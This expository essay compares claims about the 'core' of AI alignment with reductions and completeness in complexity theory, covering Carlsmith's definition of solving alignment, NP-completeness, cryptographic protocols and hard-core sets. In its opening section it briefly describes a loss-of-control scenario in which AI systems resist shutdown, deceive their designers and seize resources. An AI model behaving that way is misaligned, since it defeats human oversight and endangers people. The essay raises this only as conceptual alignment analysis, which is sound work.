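# Reductions and the search for a hard core of the AI alignment problem

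## Reductions and what it means to solve alignment

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. The worry is greatest for systems far more capable than any person, since people may be unable to check such a system's work or correct it once it acts. Researchers pursue many programmes, called alignment agendas, each built around one approach that might work. Supporters of an agenda often claim that their chosen subproblem is the core of alignment, meaning that the rest would follow from solving it.

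Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, has an exact version of that sort of claim. It uses reductions, which are procedures that turn any solver for one problem into a solver for another with a bounded amount of extra computation. Theorists have used reductions to show that a fast method for any one of tens of thousands of problems would give a fast method for all of them. Claims about the core of alignment are modeled on these results but mostly lack proofs.

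### What counts as solving alignment

People can mean very different things by "solving alignment". *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, a 2025 work by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, explains it in terms of two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems resist shutdown, deceive their designers or seize resources, against the intentions of everyone who built or used them, until they are the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. Benefits means gaining access to the main good that superintelligent AI could do, where "superintelligent" means vastly better than human experts at basically any cognitive task. The problem arises because pursuing Benefits can put Safety at risk.

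"Access" here requires only that somebody be able to use the AI to cure diseases, even if nobody does. A totalitarian regime that held a safe superintelligence and used it badly would still satisfy Benefits.

For Carlsmith, failing at alignment means failing on Safety, and there are several ways not to fail. A civilisation avoids the problem if it never builds superintelligent agents. It handles the problem if it builds them and keeps control, but feels safe using them only for limited purposes, such as mathematics research, or only in very restrictive environments. It solves the problem if it achieves both goals, builds superintelligent agents, and becomes able to draw out their main beneficial abilities safely.

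That is a lower bar than many in the field have had in mind, and Carlsmith lists five others. "Safety at all scales" requires that people can safely develop AI all the way up to the most powerful agents that could ever exist. "Fully competitive safety" requires that they can do so while keeping pace with extremely reckless rivals. "Permanent safety" rules out loss of control forever, and "near-term safety" rules it out for something like the first few decades. "Complete alignment" requires AIs that fully share the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. Solving the problem in Carlsmith's sense guarantees none of these, not even near-term safety, because a careful developer might succeed while someone else's rogue AI is already loose. He accepts this because whoever succeeded would have safe, superintelligent help with whatever came next.

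A reader's comment, *I think your definition of solving alignment here might be too broad?*, makes two objections to Carlsmith's definition. The first is that losing the benefits to misuse or failed coordination would count as not having solved alignment, which the definition's wording about access mostly answers. The second objection is stronger. The definition leaves the AI's own motives open, so a superintelligence that behaves only under intense and exploitative control could still count as solved alignment. The commenter would also add a stricter requirement that nobody rely on control much harsher than what is acceptable to do to humans today.

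### Problems, efficient algorithms and oracles

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of questions, and each question is an instance. For example, "Is 91 prime?" is an instance of the problem of deciding whether any given whole number is prime. This is a decision problem because each answer is yes or no. An algorithm solves the problem only if it answers every instance correctly.

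Theorists rate an algorithm by the most steps it takes on any instance of a given size, where size is the length of the instance when written down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* shows why length is the right measure. A number with 250 binary digits fits in a few lines of text, but it is larger than the estimated age of the universe in Planck times, the smallest unit of time physicists commonly use. A method that tries every smaller number as a divisor would therefore never finish in practice.

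An algorithm is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³. This convention is generous, since it counts even n¹⁰⁰ steps as efficient, but it excludes exponential growth such as 2ⁿ. P is the class of decision problems that some efficient algorithm solves. NP is the class of decision problems in which every yes answer has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. Every problem in P is also in NP, since the checking algorithm can ignore the proof and solve the problem directly.

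The standard example of a problem in NP is satisfiability. A formula combines variables, each either true or false, with "and", "or" and "not"; it is satisfiable if some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Checking a proposed choice is quick, but finding one that works can be much harder because n variables allow 2ⁿ choices.

P versus NP, the question of whether every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm, is still open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow holds that the two classes differ and expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

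Two results from the autumn of 2026 bear on the question without settling it. OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT (satisfiability for formulas built from three-part clauses) needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, where n is the number of variables. The new algorithm, described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is faster than every such exponential, but its running time still grows faster than every polynomial. It will not speed up computation in practice, because it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, by Szeider's calculation in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, which answers an algebraic analogue of the question in which a computation may only add and multiply. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP*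 (2026), the proof supplies no technique for computation in general.

An oracle is an imagined device that answers queries of one kind in a single step. In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, the 1971 paper that founded this line of work, Stephen Cook described a machine that writes a question on a special tape, enters a "query state", and on the next step enters a "yes" state or a "no" state. The model doesn't specify how the answer is produced. Problem A reduces to problem B, written A ≤ B, if a machine with an oracle for B can solve A in a polynomial number of steps. The oracle lets a theorist ask how much work A would still take if B could be solved in a single step.

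### One reduction worked in full

The lecture notes *NP-Completeness* (Mount, 2025) and *NP-Hardness* (Erickson, 2017) both present the classic reduction from 3SAT to a graph problem called independent set. A graph is a collection of points (vertices), some pairs of which are joined by lines (edges). The independent set problem is to decide whether a given graph contains k vertices with no edge between any two of them. In Mount's example, the vertices are friends, the edges join people who do not get along, and the host of a party wants to invite k guests with no enemies among them.

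Take the formula

(x or y or z) and (not-x or y or not-z).

The formula has two clauses, and both must be true. The graph has one vertex for each of the six entries: x, y and z for the first clause, and not-x, y and not-z for the second. Edges join the three vertices of each clause to one another, forming two triangles. Two more edges join the vertices that contradict each other, one from x to not-x and one from z to not-z. The value of k is the number of clauses, which is 2.

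The formula is satisfiable exactly when this graph has two vertices with no edge between them. Any such pair must have one vertex from each triangle, because vertices in the same triangle share an edge, leaving nine pairs to check. In the table, the rows are vertices from the first triangle, the columns are vertices from the second, and each cell shows either the edge that rules out the pair or the truth values that the pair requires.

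| | not-x | y | not-z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | edge | x true, y true | x true, z false |
| **y** | x false, y true | y true | y true, z false |
| **z** | x false, z true | y true, z true | edge |

The proof has to cover both directions. Suppose first that some choice of values satisfies the formula, for instance x true, y false and z false. Each clause then contains at least one true entry. We can pick one from each, such as x from the first clause and not-z from the second. Both are true, so they cannot contradict each other, and no edge joins them. Now suppose that two vertices have no edge between them, such as y from the first triangle and not-x from the second. Setting y to true and x to false makes both entries true, and these values cannot conflict, because an edge joins any two contradictory entries. Each clause now has a true entry, so the formula is true whatever value z takes.

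An unsatisfiable formula must produce a graph for which the answer is "no". In the smallest case, "x and not-x", each clause has a single literal. The formula becomes two vertices joined by an edge, so the graph has no independent set of size two.

In general, a formula with k clauses becomes a graph with 3k vertices, which can be drawn in polynomial time without knowing whether the formula is satisfiable. Mount's rule is that a reduction that treats some entries differently because of a guess about the final answer is very likely wrong. The translation has to be fast and leave the hard work to the solver for independent set. It preserves whether a solution exists, but not the number of solutions. Seven cells of the table are free of edges, while six of the eight possible choices of values satisfy the formula.

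This kind of reduction, called a Karp reduction, translates one instance into another, calls the solver once and returns its answer unchanged. Cook's definition also lets the machine call its oracle many times, choose later questions based on earlier answers, and use the answers in any way. Suppose the oracle reports only whether a formula is satisfiable, and someone wants values that satisfy it. For the formula above, the first call returns yes. The machine then sets x to true and calls the oracle again. The answer is still yes, so it keeps that value. Doing the same for y and then z gives, after four calls in total, a satisfying assignment in which all three variables are true. If the oracle had answered no at some step, the machine would have set that variable to false and continued. This method takes n + 1 calls for n variables. A Karp reduction can't find the values, because it handles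 only yes-or-no questions.

Every Karp reduction is also a Cook reduction, as Erickson notes, so A ≤ B covers both. But a reduction that makes many calls depends more on the oracle being right. An oracle is always right by definition, but if it gave one wrong "no" in the procedure above, that could keep every later question from leading to a solution.

### Which way the arrow points

If A ≤ B, a fast solver for B gives a fast solver for A, so if A has no fast solver, neither does B. The example shows that 3SAT ≤ independent set. A fast method for finding independent sets would therefore give a fast method for solving 3SAT, and anyone who believes 3SAT is hard must believe the same of independent set.

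Students often get the direction of a reduction backwards, so Mount interrupts his proof with "Note the direction!" and Erickson recommends a tattoo as a reminder. In ordinary English, "A reduces to B" sounds as though B were the smaller problem, which is part of the confusion. In fact, B is at least as hard as A, not counting the work of translating A into B.

To show that a new problem is hard, one has to reduce a problem already believed to be hard to the new one. Reducing an easy problem to it shows nothing about its difficulty. For example, the problem of telling whether a number is even reduces to 3SAT, because one can check the last digit and then write down a satisfiable formula if the number is even and an unsatisfiable one if it is odd. This reduction is valid, but it doesn't show that 3SAT is hard. Reductions also chain together, so if A ≤ B and B ≤ C, then A ≤ C. A problem in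 NP is complete for the class if every problem in NP reduces to it.

### The sufficiency claim and the necessity claim

Let "alignment" mean the task of meeting some stated standard, Carlsmith's or another, and let X be a subproblem, such as getting an AI to report its beliefs honestly. "X is the core" can mean two different things.

The sufficiency claim, alignment ≤ X, is that a solution to X would yield a solution to alignment. The necessity claim, X ≤ alignment, is that any solution to alignment would yield a solution to X. A core in the full sense needs both. If only sufficiency holds, X may be much harder than alignment. For example, a machine that answered every question correctly would presumably let people solve alignment, but trying to build one is a hopeless research plan. If only necessity holds, X may be a small part of alignment. An AI that does what people intend has to understand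 plain instructions, but alignment is still unsolved even though current models mostly understand them.

The borrowed notation fits alignment loosely. An instance might be one AI design together with what its users want, and a solver might be a training method that works on any such pair. Carlsmith's target looks more like a single event, in which one civilisation gets through one transition. The condition of bounded overhead still roughly applies, and without it both claims become too easy to establish.

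Mount's rule also applies to claims that solving X would be sufficient to solve alignment. Every step other than solving X must be something people could do without having already solved alignment. An argument fails this test if it says that, given X, a careful laboratory would then make sure that the AI's goals are right, because that last step is itself the alignment problem.

Necessity claims have a stranger loophole. A solution in Carlsmith's sense comes with safe access to superintelligent help, and such help might cure cancer. So "cure cancer ≤ alignment" may well be true, though nobody thinks oncology is part of the core of alignment. This is the even-number trick in reverse, because here the oracle solves the whole problem. A useful necessity claim must require that a solution to X can be obtained directly from the alignment method itself, without asking the finished AI to find one.

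Safety at all scales includes everything in Carlsmith's standard and more. Adopting it makes sufficiency harder to establish, since X has to deliver more, but makes necessity easier, since a solution to alignment contains more from which to extract X. Someone who argues for sufficiency with the modest standard in mind, and for necessity with the ambitious one, has shown only that X lies somewhere between the two versions of alignment. That would be enough if a solution to the modest version could always be turned into a solution to the ambitious one. Carlsmith hopes for help from superintelligent AIs with that step, but he allows that they might report that they cannot find a safe way to scale further.

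## Complete problems in complexity theory and cryptography

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability. Leonid Levin, working independently in the Soviet Union, published his own version in 1973. It isn't obvious how to prove such a result, because NP contains infinitely many problems, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Both men used the fact that every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm for checking proposed proofs. A method that turns the run of any such checker into a formula therefore reduces every problem in NP to satisfiability.

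The checker's memory can be written as a row of symbols, with a new row for each step. A checker that takes T steps can touch at most about T memory cells, so its run fits in a grid of about T rows and T columns. Each cell's contents after a step depend only on what that cell and its two neighbours held just before it. The translation has a true-or-false variable for each statement such as "cell 7 holds a 1 after step 12". It adds small clauses that put the instance in the first row, make each row follow from the one above by the checker's rules, and require the last row to record a "yes". The cells that would hold the proof are left free. The resulting formula can be satisfied exactly when some proof would make the checker accept.

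Later completeness proofs did not have to repeat that argument. In 1972 Richard Karp published a list of 21 complete problems, starting with satisfiability and using chains of reductions from it to prove the other 20 complete. The reduction from 3SAT to independent set extends to the clique problem, which asks whether a graph has k vertices that are all joined to one another, because swapping edges and non-edges turns one problem into the other. In Fortnow's example of clique in Computational Complexity, the head of Meta asks for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other.

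### What makes it a theorem

"Solve this and you solve them all" is a theorem about satisfiability because the class of problems is fixed, the translation into satisfiability is explicit, the computation it requires is bounded, and translations compose.

The class must be defined without mentioning the problem said to be complete for it. NP is defined this way, as the set of decision problems whose yes answers have short, checkable proofs. Without such a definition, someone who claims that a problem X is complete can quietly drop any problem that fails to reduce to X. An alignment agenda that calls X the core would likewise need a description of the problems X should cover that someone could write without having heard of X.

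Complexity theorists have also worked without a class of this kind. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether some three numbers in a list of n integers add up to zero. A clever algorithm takes about n² steps, and most researchers believed that none could take n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Fortnow's co-blogger William Gasarch counts some 15 to 20 problems that are equivalent to 3SUM under linear-time translations, so either all of them have a faster algorithm or none does. But the group has no counterpart to Cook and Levin's theorem. Gasarch's main reason for believing that satisfiability is hard is that an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. For 3SUM, he had little evidence beyond many people's failed attempts to find a faster algorithm.

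In October 2026 Anthropic produced an algorithm for 3SUM that takes about n^1.9992 steps and one for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) that takes about n^2.9995. APSP asks for the shortest route between every two points of a network, and the textbook method takes n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) derives both algorithms from one new method for multiplying long, thin matrices, then uses known reductions to speed up other problems. The reductions worked as intended even though these problems are not complete for a complexity class, but the belief that the group was hard was wrong. On a million numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves only about 1 per cent of the steps, ignoring constant factors.

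An explicit translation is a procedure that anyone can follow on any instance without further insight. Without the limit on computation, a translator could solve each instance first, as in the earlier example with even numbers, and nearly every problem would "reduce" to nearly every other.

Polynomial reductions compose because a polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so a new problem can join the list through one reduction from any problem already on it. However, the growth in instance size compounds with each reduction. Ten reductions in a row that each square the size turn an instance of size n into one of size n^1024.

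### One protocol for a whole class

None of this has yet produced an efficient algorithm for NP. The clearest positive results are on questions other than speed, where researchers found a protocol for one complete problem and could then use it for every other problem in the class.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. By the mid-1980s cryptographers had such proofs for a few problems. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found one for graph 3-colouring, the problem of deciding whether a graph's vertices can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

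Suppose the prover knows such a colouring. She shuffles the three colours at random, so that every red vertex might become blue, and locks the colour of each vertex in its own box. The sceptic picks an edge, she opens the two boxes at its ends, and he checks that the colours differ. They repeat this many times, with a fresh shuffle each time. If the graph has no valid colouring, at least one edge must lack two different colours at its ends, so on a graph with 100 edges the sceptic catches a cheating prover with probability at least 1/100 in each round. Her chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is less than 1 in 20,000. The sceptic learns nothing about the colouring because he sees only a random pair of different colours each round, which he could have made up himself. Digital versions of the locked boxes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on random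 inputs.

Since 3-colouring is NP-complete, the same protocol works for every statement in NP. The prover translates the statement into a graph and runs the protocol on that graph. To do this, she must also be able to turn her proof of the original statement into a colouring of the graph. The definition of a reduction doesn't guarantee that she can, but the standard reductions allow it.

3-colouring suited zero-knowledge proofs because a sceptic can check a colouring one edge at a time, and a single edge reveals nothing about the colouring if the prover shuffles the colours before each check. It is no harder or more important than other NP-complete problems.

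Adi Shamir's 1990 theorem that IP = PSPACE followed the same pattern. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. IP is the class of problems for which an all-powerful but untrusted prover can convince an efficient verifier by answering a series of partly random questions. Theorists already knew that everything in IP is in PSPACE. To prove the converse, Shamir only needed an interactive proof for one PSPACE-complete problem, and he chose the problem of deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. An example of such a formula is "there is an x such that for every y there is a z that makes this formula true", and deciding whether it is true is like deciding whether the first player in a game can force a win.

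The main technique, which Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had developed shortly before, turns logic into arithmetic. For example, if 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the polynomial x + y − xy equals 1 when the formula "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false. A prover's claim that three of the four choices of values satisfy the formula then becomes a claim that the polynomial's values over all four choices add up to 3.

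1. The verifier asks for the sum over y = 0 and y = 1, with x left open. The honest answer is x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. This is not a truth value, but the polynomial still has a value there. The prover must now defend the claim that the remaining sum is 5 + 1 = 6.
3. The prover sends the polynomial with x = 5, which is 5 − 4y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6.
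4. The verifier picks a random y, say 7. The prover's expression gives −23. The verifier puts x = 5 and y = 7 into the original polynomial and also gets −23.

A prover who falsely claimed a total of 4 would have to send a different straight line in step 1. Two different lines meet at most once, so for almost every random x this prover is left with another false claim, which the verifier catches in the last step. With n variables the verifier needs about n rounds, while adding up all the values directly takes 2ⁿ steps. Shamir extended the method to formulas that mix "for every" with "there is", which required keeping the polynomials from growing too complicated.

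The theorem also covers problems that don't appear in its proof, such as those in BQP, the class of problems that quantum computers can solve efficiently. As Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), BQP lies inside PSPACE, so every problem in it has an interactive proof without anyone having to design one for quantum computers.

Cryptography also has a complete problem for joint computations between two people, called oblivious transfer. A sender holds two messages and a receiver chooses one. The receiver learns that message and nothing about the other, while the sender doesn't learn which one the receiver chose. In 1988 Joe Kilian proved that two people who can perform oblivious transfer can carry out any joint computation on their private inputs, revealing only the result. For example, they can find out which of them is richer without either disclosing how much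 they have.

A simplified version shows how, assuming the participants follow the rules but try to learn what they can. Suppose Alice holds a bit a, Bob holds a bit b, and they want to compute "a and b" without showing each other anything. The symbol ⊕ means addition in which 1 ⊕ 1 = 0.

- Alice picks a random bit r and offers two messages, r and r ⊕ a.
- Bob takes the first message if b = 0 and the second if b = 1. In both cases he ends up with r ⊕ ab.
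- Alice's r and Bob's bit now add up to ab, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Neither bit reveals anything by itself.

Any computation breaks down into steps of this kind and additions, and each person can do the additions alone on their own shares. At the end they combine their shares of the result. Kilian's protocol also withstands cheating participants and needs no further assumption about which problems are hard. Oblivious transfer is itself a joint computation on private inputs, so it belongs to the class and is complete for it. The work required grows in proportion to the number of steps in the computation.

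### The permanent

The determinant of a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both add up one product for each way of choosing one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of those products a minus sign. The minus signs allow a lot of cancellation, so a computer can find determinants quickly, but nobody knows an efficient method for permanents. When every entry is 0 or 1, the permanent counts the ways to match n workers to n jobs that they can do. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing this number is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

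Valiant also set up an algebraic version of P versus NP, in which a computation can only add and multiply. VP is the class of polynomials that such computations can evaluate in a polynomial number of steps. VNP consists of sums of exponentially many values of a polynomial in VP. *The algebraic cost of a boolean sum* (2025) explains that VP versus VNP concerns the power of summing over all 2ⁿ choices, whereas P versus NP concerns the power of asking whether any of them works. Valiant proved that the permanent is complete for VNP, except in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. In those systems the permanent equals the determinant, because a minus sign makes no difference.

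Both AI-written proofs from 23 November 2026 establish that VP ≠ VNP. According to Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) additions and multiplications, where Ω hides a constant factor. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's proof, released later the same day, has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow only slightly faster than any polynomial. Without the hidden constant, Anthropic's bound is n raised to the cube root of log n, or n³ for a matrix with 2²⁷ (about 134 million) rows. The best known methods for computing the permanent take about 2ⁿ steps.

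Any hard polynomial in VNP, complete or not, would have been enough to separate the two classes. Valiant's theorem guaranteed in advance that the permanent was a safe target, because it had to be hard if anything in VNP was. Completeness also extends the new bound, with a smaller constant, to every other complete polynomial. It doesn't make all of VNP hard, since the class includes easy polynomials such as the determinant.

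Choosing the right target did not reveal which method to use. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni's Geometric Complexity Theory, a long-running programme built on advanced algebraic geometry, first aimed to separate the permanent from the determinant. Anthropic's proof separates them with essentially no algebraic geometry. It splits the problem into two cases. One is handled with an argument about the ranks of matrices, and the other with diagonalization, an old technique that constructs an object that differs from every item on a list. Fortnow declines to guess what this means for the programme.

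### Hubs without completeness

Some problems are very useful to solve even though they aren't complete for anything. We can call them hubs. The best example in cryptography is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), a way to scramble programs so that if two programs of equal size do the same thing, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled forms apart. Amit Sahai and Brent Waters showed in 2014 that iO, together with one-way functions, is enough to build much of modern cryptography.

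Their public-key encryption scheme, for example, uses a generator G, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random, and a function F with a secret key k, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. A program takes a message m and a short random string r, computes t = G(r), and outputs t along with F_k(t) ⊕ m. The owner of k publishes a scrambled copy of this program, which anyone can run to encrypt a message. The owner can decrypt by recomputing F_k(t). The danger is that the published program contains k.

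To prove the scheme secure, Sahai and Waters change it in small steps that no efficient attacker could notice. They first replace t in the encrypted message the attacker is trying to read with a truly random string t\*. The attacker can't notice this change because outputs of G look random. Almost no long string is an output of G, so the published program will almost certainly never use F_k(t\*), and they can replace its key with one that lacks this value. The programs with the old and new keys behave identically on every input, so iO guarantees that their scrambled forms look alike. The attacker then knows nothing about F_k(t\*), which hides the message.

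For years, every proposed way of building iO either was broken or rested on assumptions that few people trusted. Then in 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Sahai published a construction whose security follows from four assumptions that cryptographers had studied for other purposes.

In the terms of the previous section, iO supports claims of sufficiency but not the matching claims of necessity. Public-key encryption reduces to iO (given one-way functions), but nobody knows how to build iO from public-key encryption. Cryptographers have used public-key encryption without iO since the 1970s, and most of the cryptography in daily use would survive if someone broke iO. Cryptography is also not a fixed class that iO could be complete for, since researchers keep inventing new goals.

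Even the claims that iO is sufficient for most of cryptography depend on the existence of one-way functions. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm could replace each program with the alphabetically first program of the same size that does the same thing. Equivalent programs of the same size would then become identical, which is perfect iO, but one-way functions could not exist and nearly all of cryptography would fail. If proponents of an alignment agenda claim that "with X, we could do most of the rest", X is probably a hub, and it is worth checking what else they have assumed.

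Researchers can build reductions from a hub before anyone has proved that the hub is hard. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns equations of the form x − y = b modulo a prime. As Dana Moshkovitz states it in a talk abstract that Aaronson (2026) posted in *Podcast about the Topic*, the conjecture is that even when some assignment satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies 1 per cent. For two decades researchers reduced this problem to others, showing that if the conjecture held, the best known approximate methods for many optimization problems were also the best possible. OpenAI published a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, which turned all of those conditional results into ordinary NP-hardness results.

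### What completeness does not tell a researcher

Most NP-completeness proofs have served as reasons to stop looking for a fast algorithm that always gives the exact answer. A programmer who learns that a scheduling problem is complete looks instead for approximations, special cases or methods that usually work. This reasoning assumes that P ≠ NP, which is unproved as of December 2026, and known barriers rule out many of the obvious ways to prove it. Aaronson is 96 per cent confident that P ≠ NP. He had lowered his estimate from 97 to 95 per cent when the exponential-time hypothesis was refuted, then raised it by a point after VP ≠ VNP was proved.

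People have gained much of what an efficient algorithm for an NP-complete problem would have given them, without finding one. Satisfiability solvers handle many industrial formulas well despite the problem's worst cases. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that, apart from breaking codes, he is running out of real-world problems that would still need P = NP.

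Completeness also doesn't identify the best problem to attack, because there are so many complete problems. Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026) lists two NP-complete problems from a new textbook by Erik Demaine, Gasarch and Mohammad Hajiaghayi: deciding whether a player can reach a given level in Super Mario Brothers, and deciding whether a move in checkers forces the opponent to win. An efficient algorithm for either would settle P versus NP, but nobody expects to find one by studying Super Mario Brothers. If an alignment researcher proved that some subproblem was complete, thousands of others might be complete too, some of them much easier to think about.

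Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that if P ≠ NP, then NP contains problems that have no efficient algorithm but are not complete, because satisfiability does not reduce to them. He built one by mixing satisfiability with a trivial problem. The problem is satisfiability for instances in certain ranges of length, and the answer is always no in the ranges between them. Each satisfiability range continues until the next algorithm on a list of all efficient algorithms has failed on some instance, and each trivial range continues until the next possible reduction from satisfiability has failed on some instance.

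Ladner's problem is artificial, but factoring whole numbers is a plausible natural example. Nobody has published an efficient algorithm for it on ordinary computers, and most theorists doubt that it is complete. So the failure of every attempt to solve a problem is poor evidence that it is the core of anything. An efficient factoring algorithm could leave satisfiability as hard as before.

Finally, a valid reduction can still be too inefficient to use. If it cubes the size of an instance, an input of size 1,000 becomes one of size 1,000,000,000. The definition of NP-completeness allows this, because n³ is a polynomial.

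The algorithm that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis ran into this problem. It beats every earlier method for 3SAT on large enough formulas. Although 3SAT is NP-complete, Computational Complexity notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities and for which the best methods take roughly 2ⁿ steps. The translation into 3SAT creates too many variables. If it turned 1,000 cities into 1,000,000 variables, even a method that took the square root of the time needed for exhaustive search would take 2^500,000 steps, far more than the 2^1,000 or so that the direct method needs. Gasarch's 3SUM group avoids this by allowing only linear-time translations, because a slower one would erase the difference between n² and n^1.9992.

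Cryptographers call a reduction loose when it turns a strong attack on a scheme into only a weak attack on the underlying hard problem. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway's 1996 analysis of a signature scheme based on RSA is a standard example. Their reduction divides the attacker's chance of success by the number of times the attacker evaluates a certain public function. Suppose that breaking RSA takes about 2¹²⁸ steps and that an attacker can make 2⁶⁰ evaluations. The proof guarantees only that forging a signature takes at least about 2⁶⁸ steps, which is too few to rely on. The scheme may well be much stronger, but a user who wants a proven security level of 2¹²⁸ has to choose longer keys and accept a slower system.

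## Hard-core sets, complexity cores and kernels

Completeness compares whole problems, so it doesn't show which part of a problem is hard. Satisfiability, for example, is NP-complete, yet solvers can solve many industrial formulas quickly. People who call something the core of alignment often mean that most of the work is routine and one part is hard. Complexity theorists have several precise definitions of a problem's hard part, and these definitions pick out very different things.

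### Complexity cores

Lynch proved in *On Reducibility to Complex or Sparse Sets* (1975) that every decidable problem outside P has a complexity core, a single infinite set of inputs that is hard for every correct algorithm. Given any polynomial time limit, each such algorithm exceeds it on all but finitely many inputs in the core. The exceptions are unavoidable, because a programmer can always store finitely many answers in a table.

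Lynch's proof builds the core one input at a time, from a list of all possible programs. Stage n works like this:

1. Take the next input in order and run the first n programs on it, with a polynomial time limit that rises from stage to stage.
2. Strike off the list for good any program that finishes in time with a wrong answer.
3. If none of the remaining programs among the first n finishes in time, put the input in the core and begin stage n + 1. Otherwise go back to step 1 with the next input.

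A correct program never leaves the list, so from some stage on it is too slow for every input that joins the core. To see that every stage ends, suppose stage 12 went on forever. After the stage removed its last program, for each later input at least one remaining program would finish in time, and its answer would be right, since otherwise step 2 would have removed it. Running the remaining programs side by side and taking the first answer would then solve the problem in polynomial time, which is impossible because the problem is outside P.

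Step 2 compares each program's answer with the correct one, so whoever builds the core must slowly solve the problem on every input along the way while working through a list of all programs. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007), which considers hard instances as possible cryptographic keys, calls the construction "not practical".

A core is also a poor guide to what to work on. Any infinite part of a core is also a core, so if we split one into two infinite halves, someone given all the answers for the first half would still face a core in the second. *A classification of complexity core lattices* (1986) notes that every decidable problem outside P has infinitely many cores. If P ≠ NP, the known NP-complete problems have no largest core, because any core can be extended by infinitely many more inputs. The lemma covers every decidable problem outside P, so learning that such a problem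 has a core tells us only that it is hard.

Lynch used the lemma to prove a less obvious result. If, for any level of rarity, a problem has a Karp reduction to some problem whose slow inputs are at least that rare, then the original problem is in P. Karp reductions therefore can't confine a hard problem's difficulty to arbitrarily rare inputs. The proof shows that an efficient algorithm exists but doesn't construct one.

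### One hard set for every solver

Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 hard-core lemma is about solvers that are always fast but sometimes wrong, whereas Lynch's algorithms never make mistakes but can be slow. The solvers are circuits, networks of simple logic gates that take inputs of one fixed length. A circuit's size is its number of gates.

Suppose that every circuit of size s gets a yes-or-no function f wrong on at least 1 per cent of inputs. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting and the Tightness of the Hardcore Theorem* that different circuits may err on different inputs. It is easy to find a set of inputs that is hard for a single circuit. Kumar (2025), in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma*, combines the inputs that the circuit gets wrong with equally many that it gets right, and on this set the circuit does no better than a coin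 flip. Impagliazzo proved that there is a single set, called a hard-core set, on which this is true of all circuits at once, provided that they are somewhat smaller than s.

Impagliazzo's set contained about 1 per cent of all inputs. Thomas Holenstein raised this to 2 per cent in 2005. No larger set is possible in general, because guessing on 2 per cent of inputs produces errors on 1 per cent.

The lecture notes *Amplifying Hardness* (2006) present the proof as a game. Noam picks a small circuit, Russell picks a set containing at least 1 per cent of the inputs, and Russell pays Noam according to how much better than guessing the circuit does on that set. If Russell moves second, he never pays, since he can pick inputs on which Noam's circuit is wrong. The lemma requires him to do nearly as well when he moves first.

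John von Neumann's min-max theorem shows that the order of play doesn't matter in such a game if both players may randomize. So, with a threshold of 51 per cent, either Russell has a random mixture of sets on which every small circuit is right less than 51 per cent of the time, or Noam has a random mixture of small circuits that is right at least 51 per cent of the time on every set Russell could pick. In the first case, Russell can turn his mixture into a single hard-core set by including each input at random with a probability proportional to its weight in the mixture.

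The second case leads to a contradiction. An input is shaky if a random circuit from Noam's mixture gets it right less than 50.5 per cent of the time. Fewer than 0.99 per cent of inputs can be shaky. Otherwise Russell could pick a set of 99 parts shaky inputs and one part anything else, and even if Noam's circuits were perfect on the rest, they would average less than 0.99 × 50.5 + 0.01 × 100 = 50.995 per cent on that set.

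On any input that isn't shaky, a circuit drawn from Noam's mixture is right with probability at least 50.5 per cent. If we draw 200,000 circuits and take a majority vote, the chance that the majority is wrong on such an input is below 1 in 20,000. So for some draw, the majority errs on at most 0.005 per cent of inputs beyond the shaky ones, for a total below 1 per cent. The majority vote is itself a circuit, a little over 200,000 times the size of the small ones. If s is at least that large, this contradicts the assumption that every circuit of size s errs on at least 1 per cent of inputs, so Noam's mixture can't exist and Russell's must.

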